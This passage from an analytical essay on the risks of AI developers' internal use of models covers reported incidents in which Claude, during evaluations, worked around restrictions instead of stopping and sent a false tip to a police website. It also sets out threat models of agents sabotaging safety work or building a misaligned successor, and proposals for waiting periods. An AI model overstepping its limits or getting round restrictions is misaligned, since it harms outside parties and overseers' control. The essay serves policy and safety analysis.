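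Internal use also removes some of the pressures that he thought might hold developers back, since customers can't refuse the product and journalists can't review it. A participant in *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?*, another online discussion, compares AI agents that write a company's code and monitor its data centres to employees who might turn against it. The agents could sabotage safety work or the next model. The participant thinks people should intervene before such a system leaves the data centre, because by the time it leaves it may already have produced a misaligned successor.

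Even a test can have effects outside the company. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

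Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and nothing in these incidents suggests that Claude was seeking power. They do show that a developer can give a model real influence while believing it is only running a test. Carlsmith's category of unintentional deployment fits them fairly well. But somebody had connected the models to the live internet, so they did not break out of a sealed laboratory. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended that access for all its internal evaluations. Connecting a model to the internet is a much smaller decision than launching a product, and a company can reverse it quickly.

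### Several smaller decisions

Between training a model and depending on it, a developer has to decide whether to run it at scale, connect it to the internet, let it write the company's software, let it help build the next model, and sell it. Internal use has split the deployment step into decisions like these but has not removed it.

Each additional decision is another chance to stop a dangerous system. Suppose there are five decisions, each with a 30 percent chance of stopping it. If the chances are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one decision will stop the system. But if the same managers consult the same test results every time, the chance may be close to 30 percent. Soares's warning about linked steps applies here too, and again it supports pessimism. Small decisions also attract less scrutiny than a launch, and a company that has let a model write its software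 for a month will find it natural to let the model work on the model's successor.

Policy has begun to address that last decision. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work to make AI more powerful. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to build the next one. Both waits would come before this internal use, whether or not the company released the model, so they would cover the gap that OpenBrain exploited.

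A wait is useful only if the developer looks for problems during that time and is willing to extend the wait if it finds any. Two weeks is short, since the false police tip went undiscovered for two months.

The amount of research lost by waiting also rises with the power of the new model. Suppose a company's present model doubles the speed of its research and its new one would make research two and a half times as fast as unaided work. By waiting 90 days, the company loses the equivalent of 45 days of unaided research. If the new model would quadruple the speed, it loses 180 days' worth. The pressure to break a voluntary rule is therefore greatest when the new model is a large advance, which is also when there is most reason to examine it. A law that bound every leading developer would reduce that pressure, though not for a country that feared a foreign rival.

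Neither wait would have stopped Sable, which formed its plan during a test, not while doing research for Galvanic. If one night of testing can be fatal, the last safe decision is whether to train the model at all. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training would apply to that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares want to go much further. According to Collier, their book argues that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies train their leading models on tens of thousands.
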